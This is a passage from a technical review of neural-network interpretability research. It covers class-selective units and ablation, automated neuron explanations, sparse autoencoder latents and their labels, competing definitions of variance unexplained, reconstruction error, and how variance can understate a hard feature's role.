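Training rewards selective units when α is positive and penalises them when it is negative. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% in ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. In ResNet20, the researchers cut average selectivity to two fifths of its usual level without affecting accuracy, and to about a twentieth with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units, and found that it had not.

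A network can therefore classify images well with hardly any class-selective units. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has, because a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that suppressing selectivity during the first passes through the training data impaired learning, so selective units may help a network learn even if the finished network could do without them.

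### Selective and active units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, offer an explanation for the weak link between selectivity and damage. For a given class of images, they sorted each layer's units into a four-by-four grid by their selectivity for that class and their average activity. They then removed one cell at a time, a sixteenth of the layer, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

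In all four image networks tested, removing the group of units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, removing this group lowered the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. The effect varied widely, and for the junco, a bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places. Removing most other selective units did little damage, so a study that sorted units by selectivity alone would have averaged a few strong effects with many weak ones. In two of the networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, some of the other groups mattered too.

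The method may explain part of the pattern. Setting a very active unit to zero changes the network's state more than zeroing a less active one, so it should do more damage whatever the unit represents.

The same experiment compared ablation with linear probes trained on the same groups of units. Probes did well both on units selective for the class and on units that responded mainly to other classes, but removing the second kind did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. A researcher who chose units by probe performance would have picked many that the network did not need for the task.

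More recent work has not settled the matter. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested 35 trained image networks for units that preferred faces, bodies or scenes, with pictures that neuroscientists use to locate the corresponding brain regions. By a strict criterion, all the trained networks had such units, but none of 20 untrained networks had them for all three categories. When the networks were used to predict activity in those brain regions, removing the selective units made little difference, and using only the selective units made the predictions much worse.

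This experiment tested how well the units predict the brain, not how much the networks rely on them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite it alongside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance for a task, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed such units from networks that had learned without labels, and the networks became worse at recognising particular categories.

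Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that swapping one standard set of search pictures for another gave very different sets of selective units. In the brain, by contrast, the responses of the selective regions were highly consistent from person to person. Whether researchers label a unit in an artificial network a "face unit" may therefore depend partly on the pictures they used to search for it, much as the neurons they find with an electrode depend on the search stimulus.

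There is less evidence on language models. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron in 2019, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effect as equivocal, while Hayne and colleagues describe it as negligible. Engineers now use numerical scores to decide which neurons of a language model to delete or edit. Eswar, Seth and colleagues observe in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) that researchers rarely test directly whether these scores identify neurons with a causal role.

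### How many neurons have a good description?

To find out whether legible neurons are typical, researchers have to look at all the neurons in a network or at a random sample. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, looked at all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. No person could describe that many, so they automated the work:

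1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. A model that sees only the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on text.
3. The explanation gets a score for how closely the predictions match the real activations.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the team singled out 1,000 neurons for their explanations, or about 0.3% of the total. A random sample of 100 neurons would therefore have only about a 28% chance of including any of them.

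Some of the other 99.7% may also be possible to describe well. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose with more capable explainers and with repeated revision. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things will also score badly if the explanation mentions only one of them. The 0.3% is therefore the share of neurons that one method could describe well in 2023, but it is low enough to show that a neatly described neuron is not typical of what such methods find.

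According to The Decoder, the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. If so, neurons highlighted in small models would be an even poorer guide to large ones.

### Random latents compared with random neurons

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would yield units, called latents, that are easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, opens with four latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and states that these have straightforward interpretations and do not represent the full sets of latents.

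To test typical latents, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model than the one being studied, wrote an explanation for each and then used it to predict activations it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. The researchers also inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons themselves, and reported that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

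The latents were not just copies of legible neurons. In a random subset of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The best-matching neurons also had almost no similarity in meaning to the latents.

This is much stronger evidence than the four examples because the sample was random. But it only supports a comparison of averages, and an average can rise even if many latents remain hard to describe. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Nobody can describe what a dead latent responds to, so any figure for the share of legible latents depends on whether the dead ones are included.

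### When a label fits only the strongest activations

A label based only on a component's strongest activations can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers ran a large set of sentences through the model and listed the ones that most activated a neuron in the last layer. The neuron appeared to represent an obvious pattern that those sentences shared, but with sentences from a different dataset, it could appear to represent something else. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem.

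The paper attributes the illusion partly to the texts, because any collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English. For example, a neuron might respond to both song titles and dates. In a collection of music reviews with hardly any dates, its top sentences will all contain song titles, while in a collection of history articles they will all contain dates. A researcher who used only one collection would choose a label that fits those sentences but misses the neuron's other response.

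The other cause is the geometry of the model's activations. A direction may track a concept everywhere in activation space, only within one dataset, or only within a small region. The top sentences come from one extreme of the direction, so they can't show how far the pattern extends. The paper recommends repeating the experiments on several datasets. This would reveal the problem with the song-title neuron, but it could miss a component that means one thing at high activation and another at low activation in every dataset.

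Some researchers generate a neuron's ideal input instead of searching for one, which can also mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* retells an example from Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random noise, such as television static. Generating its ideal input may produce a plain grey square. Each pixel of the noise is most likely to be near middle grey, so the most probable image is grey all over, even though almost no sample of noise looks like that.

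### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

For each of their four example latents, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that produced each one matched the latent's label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The text matched very well for strong activations and less well for weaker ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also responded to other bridges and tourist attractions.

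Readers of the paper objected that weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and that by the paper's own ratings, the median text on which the latent is active has nothing to do with the bridge. On this view, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the latent's strongest activations and leaves out most of its behaviour.

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that rounding very weak ones down to zero can make a latent more specific without adding much reconstruction error. How serious the objection is depends on how one counts. In an invented example, a latent is active on 1,000 tokens:

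| Activation | Tokens | Tokens about the bridge | Sum of activations | Sum of squared activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 0 | 475 | 237.5 |

The label fits 5% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Those tokens account for 51% of the total activation and 95% of the total squared activation, which is more closely related to reconstruction error. None of these figures measures how the rest of the network uses the latent. If a later layer used the weak activations for another purpose, the label would miss it.

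Templeton and colleagues also fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the latent has an effect that matches its label when very strongly active. The experiment doesn't test what the latent contributes at the low levels where it is usually active.

### Precision and recall

A fuller test of a label measures both precision, the share of inputs activating the component that fit the label, and recall, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the component. If the text in the example contained 80 tokens about the bridge, the latent would have a precision of 5% and a recall of 50/80, or 62.5%. Ignoring activations below 5 would raise precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. In real latents, some weak activations fit the label, so a higher threshold usually lowers recall.

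To estimate precision accurately, a researcher has to sample from all levels of activation and weight each level by how often it occurs. If someone drew 20 tokens from each row of the table, half of them would be about the bridge, but weighting the rows by frequency would lower the precision estimate to 5%. A chart with equal numbers of examples from each level can overstate precision in the same way.

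Recall is harder to measure because it requires a collection of matching inputs gathered without using the component. Templeton and colleagues, who call it sensitivity, left it to future work, explaining that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias and that a latent may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active on average in each one. This shows that the latent can respond across languages, but the opening of an encyclopaedia article mentions the bridge very clearly, and a passing reference would be a harder test.

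Precision also depends heavily on how rare the concept is. Bau and colleagues checked their airplane unit on ImageNet, where 2 of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. A simple threshold on the unit's activation reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. Suppose it was equally accurate on both, and every class had the same number of images. Of every 100,000 images, 200 would show airplanes. About 171 of those would be above the threshold, along with about 14,400 of the other images, so only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. If the same average came from 72% accuracy on airplanes and 99.2% on the rest, about 15% would. In both cases, most images above the threshold would show something else, even though the unit plainly responds more to airplanes than to other things.

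Low recall also has more than one explanation, and one is that other latents respond to the cases a latent misses. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on many kinds of programming mistake, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. They called it a code error latent but did not claim that it responded to every error, and they suspected that many other latents represented other kinds of error. If so, a researcher who tested only this latent would find that it missed many bugs, even if the dictionary had a latent for each of them.

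## How much of a network's activity do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

The activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no latent for researchers to label or test. Researchers usually measure this gap as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Published values for recent dictionaries range from well under 1% to about a third, but they depend on the layer, the text, the formula and which tokens researchers exclude.

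### Published figures

McDougall and colleagues trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, aiming for 10 to 150 active latents per token. Reconstruction improved with wider dictionaries and with more active latents. Later users of these and other dictionaries have published figures for particular layers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compares *Gemma Scope 2* with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries that the Qwen developers released for seven of their models. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained their own dictionaries for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, with four latents per activation dimension.

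| Model and layer | Dictionary | Share unexplained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, four layers each | *Gemma Scope 2*, 16,384 latents | about 0.14 | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 31 | *Qwen-Scope*, 65,536 latents, 100 active | about 0.34 | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
| GPT-2, middle layer | Own, 3,072 latents, 64 active | 0.004 | Delisle and Tan |
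| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | Own, 14,336 latents, 64 active | 0.0004 | Delisle and Tan |

The figures in the first two rows are "reconstruction error", which may not mean FVU. If 34% is the length of the error relative to that of the activation, the relative squared error is only about 12%. The researchers tried four layers and chose layer 31 based on its reconstruction error, so the errors for the other three were presumably at least as high.

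FVU also varies within a single model. In Qwen3-1.7B, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured 0.07 to 0.18 in layers 2 to 7 and about 0.01 to 0.03 in layers 20 to 24. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on three sites in Qwen3-4B: the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks of neurons that follow them), and the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to). In the middle layers, the dictionaries explained notably less of the MLP outputs than of the other two. Across twelve image networks, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) measured FVU of 0.03 to 0.22 with about 30 latents active.

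The choice of text also has a large effect. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These explained about 15–20% more variance than the first generation of Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google trained on general text. Some of what a general dictionary misses in specialised text can therefore be learned, and an average over general text does not reveal it.

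### Competing definitions of explained variance

Researchers use the same name for several formulas. In an invented example, an autoencoder reconstructs four activations, whose mean is (10, 0), and gets the second number in each wrong by 1.

| Activation | Rebuilt version | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 0) | (16, 1) | 36 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | (4, −1) | 36 | 1 |
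| (10, 2) | (10, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (10, −2) | (10, −1) | 4 | 1 |

Four formulas in use give four different answers for this one autoencoder:

| Formula | Calculation | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error divided by total variance | 4/80 | 0.05 |
| Error divided by squared distance for each activation, then averaged | (1/36 + 1/36 + 1/4 + 1/4)/4 | 0.14 |
| FVU for each dimension, then averaged | (0/72 + 4/8)/2 | 0.25 |
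| Total squared error divided by total squared length, without subtracting the mean | 4/480 | 0.008 |

The first formula is the standard one. The second gives more weight to activations near the mean, because a small error there is large relative to their distance from the mean. The fourth counts the mean as part of what the autoencoder explains, even though a constant could supply it.

In a weekend experiment, Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, tested whether high explained variance shows that activations are sums of sparse features. He used k-means clustering, which does not assume that they are. It sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group, much like an autoencoder with a single active latent. He applied it to two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, using 4,096 or 16,384 clusters.

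In his first results, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only sparse autoencoders with more than 100 active latents matched it. Other researchers then found two problems. He had forgotten to subtract the mean, which inflated the clustering scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. More importantly, he had copied the autoencoders' scores from a public website that used the second formula, but had scored the clusters with a version of the first. When he used the standard formula for both, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as the earliest type of autoencoder. Better autoencoders often explained more than 90%.

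Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. It is still a useful reference point, because a good set of clusters is enough to explain 80% of the variance in these layers. He also found that the two formulas gave roughly proportional scores for different autoencoders on the same layer, so using either one consistently will rank them in much the same order. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, however, because the papers may use different formulas.

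### When one direction dominates

The two lowest figures in the first table, 0.004 and 0.0004, are misleading even though they come from the standard formula. Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions. Delisle and Tan found that these can make activations vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. An autoencoder can score well by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

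If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

In the invented example, the first number accounts for 72/80, or 90%, of the variance, and the autoencoder reconstructs it exactly. The FVU of 0.05 equals 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, so half of the remaining variance is unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. For GPT-2, about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained.

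The released *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries have the same problem in a milder form. Their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times their total FVU. At that ratio, a dictionary with a reported FVU of 0.10 would leave about 21% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Some other released dictionaries are less affected because of how their developers normalise activations.

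Massive activations can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, because the autoencoders reconstructed those tokens badly. With such tokens removed, the explained share was above 70% at every layer of five models, including the older Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, and above 80% at most layers. These figures may overstate how well the dictionaries perform, because they come from the formula that does not subtract the mean.

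Developers sometimes exclude tokens from training or evaluation. The *Qwen-Scope* team removed activation vectors of extreme length, mostly from first tokens, to keep training stable. McDougall and colleagues left special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, out of their evaluation. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they mean that the published error describes only a chosen set of tokens.

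### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If reconstruction error came only from features that a dictionary had no room for, making the dictionary larger would eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how error changes with size in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). As Engels and colleagues report, the best fit was a power law plus a constant:

error = c + a × n^(−b)

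Here n is the number of latents, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but c stays constant. Suppose c is 0.15, b is 0.25, and the second term is 0.15 at 16,000 latents. Making the dictionary 16 times larger halves the second term, because 16^(−0.25) is 0.5. The total falls from 0.30 to 0.225 with 256,000 latents and to about 0.19 with 4 million, and it never goes below 0.15.

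Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant came from parts of the activation with a denser structure than sparse features, such as random noise. But the constant is an extrapolation from a fit to one kind of autoencoder at a given level of sparsity, so another method might still explain the remaining activity.

### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined the error itself, using released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

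They measured success with R², the share of the variance in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. The analysis had four steps:

1. They predicted the size of the error. A linear probe took a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and used it to predict the squared length of the error. Its R² was between 70% and 95%.
2. They predicted the whole error vector, with a matrix that turns an activation into a guess at its error. The R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents.
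3. They called the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.
4. They added the predicted part to the autoencoder's reconstruction and computed the FVU again. The result is the nonlinear FVU, the share of the activation's variance that neither the autoencoder nor the linear map explains.

The reason for the split is that a missing feature should leave linear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. When the direction overlaps little with others, a linear map can recover the strength from the activation and predict that part of the error. Linear error could also arise because reconstructions tend to be slightly too short, by about 10% in the Gemma autoencoders. A map that only corrected this would predict errors pointing in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The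 actual similarity was about 0.5, so the map did more than correct the length.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, so larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues concluded that the learnable features still missing must lie in that linear part. Their fitted curve for total FVU also levelled off above the nonlinear FVU, which implies that some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary.

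The same split applies to the hypothetical FVU of 0.30. If the linear map predicts 60% of the error, the linear part is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 and the nonlinear part is 0.12. If the total levels off at 0.15 as dictionaries grow, larger dictionaries can remove 0.15 of the linear part, leaving 0.03.

| Latents | FVU | Learnable features still missing | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Linear share of the error |
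|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 256,000 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4.1 million | 0.1875 | 0.0375 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 20% |

The last column falls as the dictionary grows, as it did in the real data. Outside the middle layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew, and it also shrank when more latents were active, so the table simplifies by holding it constant.

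### Do the two parts of the error differ?

A split by formula might not correspond to any real difference, so Engels and colleagues compared the two parts. They took an autoencoder with 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left more of the variance unexplained (59% versus 54%), and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test of their descriptions. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

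All three results are consistent with nonlinear error containing fewer ordinary missing features than linear error. But the gaps in the first two are modest, and an autoencoder that leaves 54% of linear error unexplained hasn't found much sparse structure there either. Linear error may include dense activity that fills a whole subspace. A linear map can predict such activity even if no part of it is a feature that someone could name.

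A better method of choosing latents for each activation reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Outputs from the autoencoders on the preceding components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and only 6–10% of the total error.

The medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues left less error than the general dictionaries, and that error was less linear. This is partial evidence that narrower training let the autoencoder learn features that a general one has to leave out.

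Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, which matters more for a study of selection than the split does. They predicted a large dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a small dictionary's error on that token by a fixed number. The predictions were accurate even for dictionaries of very different sizes, though less accurate as the gap widened. A researcher who moves from 16,000 latents to a million therefore gets a finer description of the activity that was already well described, but the same tokens still have the largest errors.

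### The model's loss after substitution

Reconstruction error matters more if the network depends on what is missing. To test this, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the network carry on from there, and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Some report the increase in loss directly. Others report the loss recovered:

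loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The "loss with zeros" is what the model scores when every number in the activation is replaced by zero.

Modern dictionaries score well on this measure. For Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values of about 0.97 to 0.99 for dictionaries with around 64,000 latents, 63 to 170 of them active. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 0.991 to 0.993 for layer 18 of the same model on a similar score, where 1 means the substitution changes nothing.

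These scores look good partly because they compare the autoencoder with zeroing a whole layer, which can wreck a language model. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.1, the autoencoder recovers 99%. Compared with a crude replacement that does less damage and gives a loss of 4, the same autoencoder would recover 95%. An increase of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average, and developers use a great deal of computing power to lower loss by that much. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

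Loss and FVU can also rank dictionaries differently. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was about the same for residual stream, MLP and attention dictionaries, but substituting the residual stream reconstructions did the most damage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* found that in Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for MLP outputs preserved the model's performance better than those for attention outputs, even though the MLP dictionaries explained less variance in the middle layers.

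The same applies to transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and which researchers use to trace circuits. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) paper found that they raised the loss more than ordinary autoencoders on MLP outputs with the same number of active latents. (Researchers who trace circuits often carry the unexplained remainder along as separate "error nodes".)

### Are the errors unusually damaging?

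In 2024, Gurnee argued that reconstruction errors were pathological. He found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. If autoencoders were missing only unimportant noise, one would expect the reconstruction to raise the loss less.

Two later studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, challenged the comparison. According to Engels and colleagues, the researchers replaced the random direction with the direction of the difference between two real activations. Compared with this baseline, the errors no longer looked unusually damaging.

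The choice of baseline matters because real activations do not fill their space evenly. Suppose activations have 512 dimensions but vary almost entirely within 50 of them. A random step puts on average only 50/512, or about 10%, of its squared length into those 50 dimensions. If the network mostly ignores the other dimensions, the random step will do little harm. A step from one real activation towards another will stay within the 50 dimensions, as will most reconstruction errors.

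In the later baseline comparison, autoencoder errors do about as much damage as moving the activation an equal distance towards that of a different text. They are therefore harmful, but not unusually so for their size. Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error contribute to the damage. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

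*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the reconstruction gave a lower loss than the original activation. The error was almost perpendicular to the gradient, the direction in which a small change would alter the loss most. Adding back the perpendicular part of the error raised the loss by 0.33, so in that experiment the autoencoder seems to have removed something that was hurting the predictions. A lower loss is still a departure from the network's normal behaviour, and explaining that behaviour includes explaining its mistakes.

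### Dense latents

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, even though sparse autoencoders are designed to find sparse features. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 100 active per token, the average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, so one that is active on 10% is active about 16 times as often as average. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B were active on 3–7% of tokens on average.

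Dense latents, which are active on many tokens, are harder to label than latents that respond to one rare word. A latent that is active on a third of all tokens might track something like position in the text, or it might help reconstruct activations without representing anything in particular. In McDougall and colleagues' automated test of descriptions, scores were slightly lower for latents that were active more often.

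At least some dense latents reflect the geometry of activations. Delisle and Tan cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found pairs of dense latents in the first Gemma Scope dictionaries that pointed in opposite directions along the first principal component. A latent's value can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Delisle and Tan found a related effect: their autoencoders often built the dominant direction from 38 to 106 latents that each pointed partly along it, rather than from a single latent. When they retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, the dominant direction was the same but almost none of these latents reappeared, so labels for them would describe an artifact of one training run.

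Developers can train sparse autoencoders to avoid dense latents. McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that were active too often and, with an aggressive setting, eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The resulting dictionary is easier to label, but the penalty does not change the network. If the network carries some information on most tokens, the autoencoder has to spread it over sparser latents or leave it in the error, where no one will try to interpret it. The penalty therefore influences which parts of the network's activity researchers study.

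### What FVU cannot show

A dictionary can have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still miss most of a layer's features. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features, and ten of them are so common and strong that they account for 90% of the variance. A dictionary that captured only those ten would have an FVU of 0.10 while missing 99% of the features. The missing features could include rare concepts and signals that vary little but that the network depends on.

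A lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't necessarily make a dictionary easier to interpret. In *Gemma Scope 2*, allowing more active latents and using wider dictionaries improved reconstruction but had little effect on interpretability scores.

A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on a randomly initialized, untrained copy, and they explained about the same fraction of the variance in both. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so in this model the score mostly reflected how compressible the activations were. Researchers need to compare a dictionary's FVU with a null baseline of this kind before treating it as a measure of how much of the network's learned structure the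 dictionary has captured.

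## Does a large share of the variance mean a large role?

A dictionary with an FVU of 0.05 explains 95% of what the network does only if the network relies on each signal in proportion to its variance. Lampinen and colleagues examined this assumption in small networks that had learned known features and found it far from true.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In experiments first published in 2024, three of the researchers trained a small network to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about a string of ones and zeros. The first answer was a linear feature of the string, meaning that a single weighted sum of the digits can determine it. The second was a highly nonlinear feature, which no such sum can determine. The trained network answered both questions without mistakes on strings it had not seen in training.

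The researchers then looked at the last hidden layer. The two features have the same role there, because the network computes each answer from a weighted sum of the layer's activity. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that activity, and the hard one only about 5%.

The final weights can make up for such a gap in variance, because variance reflects how far a signal moves the activation but not what the next layer multiplies it by. In an invented example, the easy and hard features move the activation along perpendicular directions, the easy one by 3 units either way and the hard one by 1. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature has 90% of the total. If the final weights multiply the easy feature's signal by 1 and the hard feature's by 3, each answer depends on a signal of plus or minus 3.

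However, a weak signal is easier to disrupt. In the same example, an error of 1 unit could wipe out the hard feature but would weaken the easy one by only a third. Lampinen and colleagues accept that differences in variance have such consequences.

Individual units showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one, especially if they were very active. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that best explained its activity would have assigned few units to the hard feature.

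The exact figures come from one small network, but the researchers found similar imbalances in transformers (the design behind language models) and in image networks. They also cite related results from larger models trained on more natural data.

### Why the hard feature has so little variance

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and the features they learn first end up with more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features more common in the training data also accounted for more of the variance, partly because the network learned them sooner.

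The rest of the explanation depends on how many ways there are to compute a feature. All the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent, in the sense that a linear transformation turns one into another. Nonlinear features can have several that are not. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it from either of these pairs of hidden units:

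| Inputs A and B | "A without B", "B without A" | "A or B", "A and B" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Adding the first pair gives XOR, and so does subtracting "A and B" from "A or B". But the first pair has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the second pair has the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can fully convert either pair into the other.

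A large network can use a mixture of such solutions. This spreads the variance from one computation over many dimensions, and little of it follows the final feature directly. Lampinen and colleagues explained part of the gap by accounting for all the possible solutions, and most of it by also accounting for the order of learning. They could do this only because they knew every solution in advance, which researchers rarely do outside a toy problem.

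### What the imbalance hides

In the two-question network, the first few principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed almost nothing about the hard one. A researcher who looked only at these components would have concluded that the network did only one task.

Comparisons between networks were similarly misleading. Representational similarity analysis measures how alike a network's activations are for each pair of inputs and checks whether the same pairs are alike in another network. By this measure, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks.

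Sparse autoencoders probably have the same bias, although these experiments did not include any. They can use only a limited number of latents at once, and reconstructing a feature that accounts for 50% of the variance lowers the squared error far more than reconstructing one that accounts for 5%.

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of how different a system's activity can look from what it computes. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version of the RSA cipher shows the principle for multiplication. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any calculation built from addition and multiplication.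 Someone who inspected the intermediate numbers without the key would find no readable trace of the quantities involved.

This proves that a system can compute reliably without any legible representation, but it is weak evidence about trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

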